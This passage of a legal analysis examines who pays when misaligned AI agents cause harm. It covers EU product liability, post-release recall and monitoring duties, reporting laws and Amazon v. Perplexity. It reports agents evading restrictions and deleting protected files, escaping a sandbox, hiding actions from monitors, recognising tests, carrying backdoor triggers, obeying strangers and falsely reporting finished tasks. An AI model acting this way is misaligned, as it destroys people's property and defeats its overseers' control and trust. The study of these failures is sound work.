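The 1985 directive let each country exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for every product, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body, such as blood. Under Article 18 of the new directive, countries may keep exclusions like these if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026.

A country that wants a new exclusion has less freedom, because it must limit the exclusion to specific categories of product, show that it serves the public interest and keep it proportionate. It must also wait six months after notifying the Commission, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. AI agents could be one of these categories, so a government could make developers pay for harm caused by undiscoverable misalignment without changing the rule for products such as cars.

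Countries also have until 9 December to pass laws implementing the directive, and Sweden is set to miss that date by about three weeks. According to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a committee backed a new product liability act in November that would apply from 1 January 2027. The act would extend liability from physical products to standalone software.

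The delay could matter to victims because a directive binds governments, and a person generally cannot use it to sue a company until her country has passed a law implementing it. A Swedish family whose agent first went on sale in mid-December might have no strict liability claim, and the developer would then not need the defence.

### What a producer is presumed to know

Britain has left the EU, but its statute still contains the 1985 defence in slightly different words. Under that wording, the defence depends on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission took Britain to court over this, arguing that it turned strict liability into negligence because a company could avoid liability by taking its industry's usual precautions.

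The Commission lost Case C-300/95, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), because it had not shown that British courts would apply the UK statute more leniently than EU law allows. But the European Court of Justice set a demanding standard for the development risks defence. The producer must prove that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, in any industry, could not have revealed the defect. The producer's actual knowledge is irrelevant, because the court presumes that it was well informed. The main limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

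Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: a researcher in Manchuria publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read. Tesauro also thought that a single scientist's accessible warning could be enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if other scientists disagreed. The court did not adopt everything in Tesauro's opinion, but misalignment would count as foreseeable even under a much stricter test, because so many researchers and developers have warned about it.

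Under this standard, the photo agent's developer cannot excuse itself by showing that it ran the same tests as its competitors. If a university laboratory had published a better test, the developer should have known about it.

### Exploding bottles and infected blood

A producer that says nobody could have found the defect may mean either that science had not yet recognised the danger or that the danger was known but no test could pick out the dangerous item. AI developers are more likely to make the second claim, and courts in Germany and England have rejected it.

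In the German case, a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. It had a hairline crack that the bottling company had missed, even though the company inspected its reused bottles repeatedly with modern equipment. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused the defence because producers already knew that cracked bottles could explode. It made no difference that the company could not find the crack in this one. The court also took the view that the defence does not cover manufacturing defects. On that view, a developer could not use the defence if a court classed its agent's misaligned goal as a manufacturing defect.

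*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned 114 people in England who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis, but for part of the period in dispute they had no way to screen for it. Mr Justice Burton held the blood authorities liable anyway. On Burton's reading, the defence can cover a defect that occurs only in occasional items, but it ends once the producer knows, or should know from accessible information, that the defect can occur.

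This may look harsh, but a producer that knows some of its products are dangerous can insure itself, raise its prices or stop selling, even if it can't tell which products are the dangerous ones. The blood authorities could hardly stop supplying blood, so the rule was harder on them than it would be on a company that sells photo-organizing software.

Courts elsewhere have been more lenient toward producers. In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for HIV-infected blood because the tests of the time could not detect the infection in that donation. Australian judges, applying a similarly worded statute, accepted it for oysters contaminated with hepatitis A because the only way to test an oyster was to destroy it. Both dangers were well known. The European Court of Justice has not settled the disagreement. The directive's wording allows either view, because "the defectiveness" could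 mean this type of defect or the defect in this particular product.

Burton's judgment has also lost some authority on a related point. He refused to consider whether the producer could have avoided the defect when deciding what safety the public was entitled to expect. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, another English judge thought avoidability could be relevant. A developer who loses the development risks defence could therefore still rely on undetectability at the earlier stage of deciding whether the agent was defective, by arguing that nobody is entitled to expect an agent to be free of faults that no test can find.

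### A known danger in a particular model

Under the German and English approach, the photo agent's developer should lose, because developers' own warnings had made it public knowledge that agents sometimes get around restrictions to finish a job. Like the supplier of the bag of blood, the developer knew that such products could carry the defect but could not tell whether this one did.

The comparison is imperfect because a blood service supplies many different bags, most of them safe, while every customer of the photo agent gets a copy of the same model. One missed defect could therefore hurt thousands of families at once. This means refusing the defence would cost the developer more, but it would also give the developer a stronger reason to search thoroughly for defects before selling the model.

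A defect can be hard to find without being undiscoverable, so it matters how thoroughly the developer searched. Suppose an agent changes a label in one job out of every 100,000. A developer that tests it on 1,000 jobs has about a 1% chance of seeing a changed label. For a 95% chance, it would need about 300,000 test jobs. If customers run a million jobs a day, the agent will change about ten labels a day. A developer that stopped at 1,000 tests did not test as far as scientific knowledge allowed, and the European Court of Justice made no exception for tests that cost a lot.

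More tests help much less if the agent can recognise them. An agent that behaves well whenever its situation looks like a test could pass all 300,000 and still change labels for real customers. This is the strongest sense in which misalignment can be undetectable.

Developers have also missed things that ordinary methods could find. Anthropic's first search missed its January break-in, and staff found the relevant transcripts only while gathering records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, mentions that Anthropic had previously missed an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. Neither failure would support a defence of undetectability, because finding the break-in and the gap required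 no new science.

### What current tests can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which that commentary discusses, puts the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings at "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in everything they do. The argument combines several weaker pieces of evidence, including experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones and the results of its alignment tests. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that misalignment appearing only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

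Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, the organisation that investigated OpenAI's agents, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

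Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. The reviewers were also assessing the risk of catastrophe, which could be low even if agents regularly deleted people's photographs.

The review gives a developer that wants to use the defence good evidence that current tests can miss misalignment. It is equally good evidence that people knew this, which weakens the defence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already raised the possibility of misaligned reasoning that evaluations might not reveal. Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, writes more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful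 AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests.

A company that first sells an agent in the EU after 8 December 2026 will therefore find it hard to argue that undetected misalignment was a surprise. If a court follows the bottle and blood cases, expert testimony that no test could have found the bad goal helps to prove that the company sold the agent knowing it might have one.

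Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Burton's judgment suggests that unpublished research inside one company is not accessible to others. A rival that made the same mistake might therefore be able to argue that it had no access to these examples, but Anthropic could hardly argue the same.

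### The best case for the defence

The defence is more persuasive when an AI system fails in a way that nobody has seen before. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code had led it to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Suppose a company had accidentally trained its household assistant on similar code in 2024, and the assistant had then told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. The company could truthfully say that it had no reason to expect the code to have this effect.

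The user's lawyer would reply that misalignment in general was already well known, but that seems too broad. The company could know that training can go wrong without knowing to worry about the code, just as a person can know that drugs have side effects without knowing which drug will damage the liver. If such general knowledge defeated the defence, no AI developer could ever use it.

The lawyer's better reply is that the company could have found the problem by asking the model ordinary questions, as the researchers did. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and a tester can discover that a model gives deadly advice without understanding why. But the researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a message contained a particular trigger, and a tester who did not know the trigger would probably have missed it. A failure that was both new in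 kind and undetectable by the best available tests might reasonably qualify for the defence, at least until somebody published it.

Supporters of the defence also worry about innovation. A bottling company can estimate how often its bottles explode. If one bottle in ten million injures somebody and the average claim is €50,000, the risk costs half a cent per bottle. Nobody can make that calculation for an unfamiliar kind of AI failure that might affect every customer on the same day, so insurers may refuse to cover it or charge more than a small company can afford. A 2004 study for the European Commission by the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, concluded that the defence did a lot to balance innovation against consumer protection.

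Finland and Luxembourg have managed without the development risk defence for decades, though they are too small to show what would happen in a large market. The stronger reply is that the family can't calculate the risk either, and has far fewer ways to reduce it. A developer that is unsure about its agent can release it to a few customers first or limit what it can delete. If a risk is too uncertain for any insurer to cover, that is also a reason to be cautious about leaving it with the public.

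The defence may also give AI companies another reason to study misalignment less. A single company gains little from its own ignorance, because the court looks at the most advanced accessible knowledge. But a handful of companies do much of the research, so together they have more influence over what is known about misalignment than bottling companies had over what was known about glass. If they all did less research, or published less of it, more defects would count as undiscoverable.

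Claimants like the family could often avoid this argument by describing the defect differently. The family could say the agent was defective because it deleted albums permanently when it could have moved them to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. Anyone could have discovered that before the agent went on sale. The family would not need to show what the agent had learned, and the state of research on misalignment would be irrelevant.

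### The American rule

The United States has no single equivalent of the development risks defence. The effect of what American lawyers call the "state of the art" depends on the type of defect. It does not excuse a manufacturing defect. In a design case, a safer alternative usually must have been feasible when the developer sold the agent, so the limits of knowledge at that time weaken the family's case from the start.

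The rule on warnings is similar in most states. In 1982, New Jersey's Supreme Court held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers that they said nobody could have known about, but two years later it largely limited that decision to the facts of that case. In 1991, California's Supreme Court ruled in another asbestos case that a producer has to warn only of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available.

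American families may therefore have more trouble than European ones when a bad goal is undetectable, because the burden of proof often falls on the claimant rather than on the producer, as it would in Europe. The 30-day folder would help American families too, because they could point to it as a safer design that any developer could have offered.

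## Duties to monitor, recall and shut down agents after release

Even if an American court accepts that nobody could have found an agent's bad goal before the sale, the developer can still be liable for what it did afterwards. Suppose the company that sold the furniture retailer its cloud agent learns on a Monday that the agent has been rewriting "do not delete" labels for other customers. On Friday the agent rewrites the label on the supplier's drawings and deletes them. The supplier can concede that the agent was as safe as anyone knew how to make it when it was sold, and still base a claim on how the company responded between Monday and Friday.

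That question is of little use for most products, because the manufacturer loses control when it sells them. A company that sold a ladder ten years ago can't inspect it or take it off the wall. But many AI developers keep the model. The retailer sends its instructions over the internet to the developer's servers, where the developer can read the logs, retrain the model, withdraw a permission or stop the agent. The developer had known of the danger for four days when, on Friday, it supplied the computing power the agent used to delete the drawings.

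### Warning and recall in the common law

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) volume on products deals with warnings after a sale. A seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have warned, even if the product was not defective when it was sold. A reasonable seller would warn when:

- it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property;
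- it can identify the people to warn, and they probably don't know about the risk;
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost.

A ladder company may owe no warning because it often does not know who owns its ladders. A company that has the retailer's email address and a live connection to its agent cannot use that excuse. However, some states impose the duty to warn only if the product was already defective when sold, and in those states the supplier's concession would be decisive.

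The Restatement's commentary treats constant monitoring of products in use as too burdensome for nearly all sellers except the makers of prescription drugs and medical devices, though a seller with reason to suspect a serious new risk may have to investigate. A hosted agent is closer to a drug than to most products in how burdensome it is to monitor, because a record of its work already passes through the developer's servers.

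*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring OpenAI's research models adds roughly 20% to the computing they use. If the retailer's agent uses $200 of computing a month, monitoring it at the same rate would cost $480 a year. In the earlier example, where one customer in 2,000 loses $100,000 worth of files each year, the average loss is $50 per customer. Those deletions alone would not justify full monitoring, although a simple program that checks only permanent deletions might cost a few dollars. The case for full monitoring is much stronger when an agent can break into other people's computers.

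Courts are more reluctant to require recalls. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily and does it carelessly. Courts hesitate partly because recalls are expensive, and partly because manufacturers might be slower to improve their products if every improvement obliged them to recall older ones. Judges also tend to think that regulators can weigh these concerns better than juries can. In a 1993 case about a farm cultivator that injured its user, the Kansas Supreme Court accepted a duty to warn after the sale but left recalls to legislators and agencies.

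Some courts are more willing to hold manufacturers liable for what they fail to do after a sale. California's standard jury instructions let jurors find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall a product that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled. In England in 1978, a judge held British Leyland liable after a wheel came off an Austin Allegro on the motorway. The company knew that other Allegros had been losing wheels, and it had told its dealers but not the owners.

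Regulators can order recalls of cars, and manufacturers can now carry out some recalls remotely. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and addressed the problem by sending them new software. No American agency has an equivalent power over an AI agent that manages cloud storage, so the official order that section 11 usually requires is unlikely to exist.

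The reasons for judicial caution hardly apply to a hosted agent, though. The software company doesn't have to find or ship anything, and it can turn off permanent deletion while leaving the rest of the agent running. A court might treat the case as ordinary negligence rather than a failure to recall, on the grounds that the company knowingly kept supplying a dangerous service from Monday to Friday. Courts haven't settled this for AI agents, but it is the supplier's best argument, and it works even if the agent counts as a service and the Restatement's rules on products don't apply.

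### The European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that continue after a system is released. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The provider (roughly, the developer) must collect and analyse evidence of how such a system performs throughout its life. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

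Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act by regulation in July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside other products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). National authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026, well before most of the rules they will enforce take effect.

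The retailer's agent would probably fall outside these rules even in 2028, because cutting a storage bill is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, so an agent with a routine task and the master password can do a lot of damage without counting as high-risk.

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Since August 2025, their providers have had to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This makes the Act the only law discussed here that clearly lets an official take a general-purpose model off the market. The July amendments gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick,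 *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The Act doesn't give the supplier compensation, but it may still help the supplier in court, because a provider that ignored a statutory duty to correct a known fault will find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care. The EU's product liability directive links the duty to correct faults with liability more directly, because it makes a manufacturer liable for defects caused by its failure to supply a safety update for software it still controls.

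### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, reporting duties come mainly from state laws. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. The table compares both laws with the European rules.

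| Law | Who must report what | Deadline | Highest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to property | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers: serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Since August 2025 |
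| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor might find a monitoring gap that the developer had missed or chosen not to disclose.

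California's and New York's disclosure laws do not require a developer to switch off a model, whatever the developer reports. New York's legislature voted to forbid developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, described members of Congress stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

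The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but it might qualify under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI could argue either way about whether the attack showed such a risk, but the deletion of a supplier's drawings clearly would not.

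A report also might not reach the victim. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and only the Attorney General can seek the fines. If an agent damaged a small website, its owner might therefore learn nothing from the report, even if the developer had complied fully.

SB 53 could have more force through another provision, which lets the Attorney General seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. California's Attorney General alleges in his suit over the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but the complaint's heading lists the state's older statutes on unfair competition and nuisance. Which policy a company broke may matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those of the AI Act, while its separate Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond them. A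 company has an incentive to put its more ambitious promises in whichever document is harder to enforce.

### How OpenAI has used its control

OpenAI's conduct since July shows some of what a developer can do once it has reason to worry. On 20 July, before it had publicly connected its agents to the attack, the company reported a separate problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Its staff had been using a model it had trained for long tasks, and saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests. Duties after release are meant for cases like this, in which a developer learns something from use that it had not learned from testing.

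After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools.

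Ruiz's newsletter *Did OpenAI lose control?* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had paused training for a second time within weeks, after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government sites.

No regulator ordered either of OpenAI's pauses, and other developers were free to continue. Anthropic argued in August that it had no need to slow down while its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A claimant suing another developer could use OpenAI's pauses to show that stopping is practical. The claimant would find it harder to show that every careful developer would have stopped, because two of the leading companies publicly disagreed about whether to do so.

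OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop too. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the software running the models checks whether a job still has permission each time it requests more output, and that the delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. OpenAI says it already has separate ways to take down the models it serves to customers.

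The 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's rules, published in August, say that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the highest-priority alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The whole process could take just over an hour, although the monitoring software can also pause some jobs directly.

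Halting the agent within an hour could have interrupted much of the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted more than two days, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in about nine seconds. A halt also stops only the model, so a program that the agent has already started on someone else's server may keep running.

All of this depends on the monitoring. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, with access to the system's code and about a dozen OpenAI staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. They studied the system as it stood on 21 July, without the changes then under way. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*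 (2026), some of the flaws could have let agents hide their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

The test also changes OpenAI's legal position. The researchers gave the company a 61-page report. If an agent later caused damage through a weakness that the report described and OpenAI had not fixed, the company could hardly claim it was unaware. Developers that invite outside testing therefore take on the same legal risk as those that publish their own safety research, which is a good argument for compulsory audits like those in Illinois.

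### Three versions of the retailer's agent

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes that liability for an agent should depend on who controls it. Of its five levels of autonomy, the user supervises closely and keeps most of the liability at the lowest, while the developer bears more of it at the highest. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving cars. Under that law, a person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and an insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

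The proposal assumes that the developer gains whatever control the user gives up. Whether this happens depends on where the model runs, as three versions of the retailer's agent show. In each version, the agent rewrites a label and deletes the supplier's drawings because of a fault that nobody could have discovered before release.

**The software company hosts the agent.** Here the assumption is right. The company learned of the danger on Monday and could have turned off permanent deletion for everyone that afternoon. Suppose it has 10,000 customers. At the rate in the earlier example, five of them would each lose $100,000 a year, or about $1,370 a day in total. Keeping unwanted files for longer might cost each customer five cents a day, or $500 in total, so a careful company would have turned permanent deletion off. Shutting the agent down completely might cost each customer $5 a day, or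 $50,000 in total, which is far more than the losses it would prevent. The supplier has a good claim even though the company was not at fault when it sold the agent, so the liability gap is smaller than it would be for an ordinary product with the same hidden fault.

The claim would fail if this had been the first label the agent rewrote, because no earlier rewrite would have alerted the company. It would also be weaker if the company had chosen not to look at its logs. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable company would have looked, and the defence could point out that the Restatement generally does not require monitoring.

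**The retailer builds its own agent on a hosted model.** Its engineers write the software that connects the model to the cloud account, and the retailer pays the developer for each request. The developer can see the requests and cut off the retailer's access. But it may not know that "delete folder 12" refers to somebody else's drawings, and its contract may limit how long it can keep the requests. The retailer knows whose folder it is and can withdraw the agent's permissions, but it can't retrain the model.

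Control after release can also cause harm in this arrangement. Suppose the developer updates its model to make it more persistent, and the next day the retailer's agent rewrites a label after leaving labels alone for a year. The retailer changed nothing and may not have been told about the update. The supplier could argue that the developer should have tested the update or let customers keep the old version, and that the retailer should have retested its agent. The developer and retailer may both be liable, so there isn't necessarily a legal gap, but each holds only part of the evidence and has a reason to blame the other.

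**The retailer downloads the model's weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anybody with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can't see, change or stop the retailer's copy. It can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it may not know who has the old version, and the retailer may never install the new one. This makes two of the four conditions in section 10 hard to meet. Interface's scale would place this agent at the same level as a hosted one with the same autonomy, even though the developer no longer controls it.

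The retailer still controls its own copy and is the obvious defendant. If it ignored a published warning, the supplier has an easier case against it. British law on self-driving cars similarly lets an insurer limit what it pays an owner who failed to install a safety-critical update. The developer's responsibility rests on its decision to publish the model. A company that knows it can never recall a model has more reason to test it first, but if the tests were as good as science allowed, the supplier has little basis for a claim against the company. The EU's product liability directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, though a business that builds such a model into a product it sells can be liable for the result.

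The gap is widest when no known business runs the copy. If an anonymous person runs a modified copy on a rented server and it breaks into the supplier's account, the supplier can't identify who deployed it, and the developer can't intervene. The company that rents out the server could shut the server down, but none of the AI laws described here requires the company to check what its customers' agents do.

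## Who acted, when users and agents pass tasks to other agents

Even when a court can identify everyone involved, it may have to decide to whom an agent's act should be attributed. The simplest chain has one user and one agent, and the most important ruling on it so far came from a dispute about shopping.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that the start-up's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch, but Perplexity carried on. Perplexity also chose not to have the browser send a line of text identifying the agent, which would have made it easy for Amazon to block.

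Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An appeals panel suspended the order while Perplexity appealed.

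On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026), writing for three judges, concluded that Amazon would probably lose because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

This depends on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for running shoes, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The browser on the user's computer then contacts Amazon. According to the evidence before the judges, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon.

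The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person or company, and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser.

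Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, which kept sending messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook.

The ruling gives more weight to which computer makes the connection than to who decides what it will do. Amazon argued that the agent's conduct was Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers computed how to navigate the store. The law firm Ropes & Gray concludes that a product's architecture matters, because a developer is more likely to be treated as the one who accessed other companies' servers if its agent contacts them directly. A developer whose agent manages cloud storage from the developer's own servers might well be treated as the one who accessed that storage.

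The judges were only predicting who would win. They did not rule on tort claims, or on whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself. They noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service, which can be effective. Ropes & Gray point out that LinkedIn failed to stop a data-scraping company with the hacking statute but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found a breach of its user agreement.

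Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what its servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that, the ruling may not protect Perplexity for long. The new complaint also relies on contract law, as does a message Amazon began showing to people who shop with Muse, Meta's agent. The message told them that an unauthorised agent breaches conditions Amazon's customers have accepted, and under contract law that makes the user an obvious target.

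### No user, or a user who asked for something else

Nobody outside OpenAI asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI started them on its own machines, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that any "access" was OpenAI's. This helps claimants who rely on the access laws, such as LASST, show who acted, but they still have to prove the required intent or knowledge.

It is harder to say who acted when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a shopper asks for the cheapest running shoes, and the agent breaks into a seller's private records to find the lowest price the seller will accept. The shopper's browser made the connection, but she did not intend to enter those records. The suggestion to enter them came from the developer's servers, but on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that alone isn't access. The agent can't commit the offence. Perhaps nobody committed it, which would be a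 culpability gap produced by dividing one act between two parties. The seller could still sue for negligence.

A court could avoid that result by finding that the developer controlled the agent. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision as better than Chesney's. In comments on that post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a provider may become the legally relevant actor by crossing "some undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and high defence costs as courts try to find that line.

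### How a condition gets lost

The retailer in the cloud storage example might build a coordinating agent that passes tasks to two others. A start-up sells the first, which sorts files, and a larger company sells the second, which deletes them. The manager tells the coordinating agent to cut the bill by a fifth and leave other firms' files alone.

The coordinating agent asks the sorting agent for a list of large files that nobody has opened this year. The list includes the supplier's drawings, with a note that the owner is unclear. The coordinating agent then sends the list to the deletion agent under the heading "files to remove", without the note. The deletion agent follows its instructions exactly, but the manager's condition was lost at the first handover and the sorting agent's note was lost at the second.

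Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, help explain why this is likely to happen. They treat the user as a principal, the legal term for someone who delegates a task to an agent. A principal's instructions are always incomplete, because anticipating every situation would take too much effort. Language models can also behave differently when somebody rewords an instruction without changing its meaning, and an agent that passes on a task usually rewords it. An agent may also share confidential information without its principal's authorisation.

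Under American law, the supplier could sue the retailer, as the agent's principal, for carelessness in choosing the agent (negligent selection) or in supervising it (negligent supervision). Gabison and Xian think that once an agent chooses other agents, a claim is more likely to be about supervision. That seems right, since the manager never chose the deletion agent and may not know that it exists. But a court can find that a manager was careless to let an agent hire others without checking on them.

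Gabison and Xian also consider making the principal vicariously liable for the agent's wrongs, and assume that the principal has enough control over the agent to justify this. But few principals have much control over an agent that their own agent hired, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can be vicariously liable for what software does.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed authority over AI agents break down in practice. They gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat service and virtual computers for running commands. Some agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the others Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could write to it too. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

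Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to people posing as their owners. Unsafe practices and defamatory claims spread from one agent to another. In a dispute over keeping a secret, one agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A false report like that is more dangerous in a chain of agents, because the next agent may act on it before any person sees it.

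These cases also complicate the Ninth Circuit's answer that the user did it, which works when there is one user. If a stranger tells the retailer's agent to delete a folder and the agent obeys, the stranger gave the order, the retailer supplied the access, and the developer trained a model that did not distinguish the stranger from the retailer.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases that researchers deliberately provoked, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The agents also resisted some attacks, refusing to help forge an email or to tamper with data, and in one case agents coordinated over a suspicious request. People initiated most of the agents' actions, partly because the software for scheduling tasks kept failing.

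### Who pays when one company is bankrupt

Suppose the lost drawings were worth $1 million, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the retailer, 30% on the start-up that made the sorting agent and 20% on the company that made the deletion agent. The start-up is insolvent and has no insurance.

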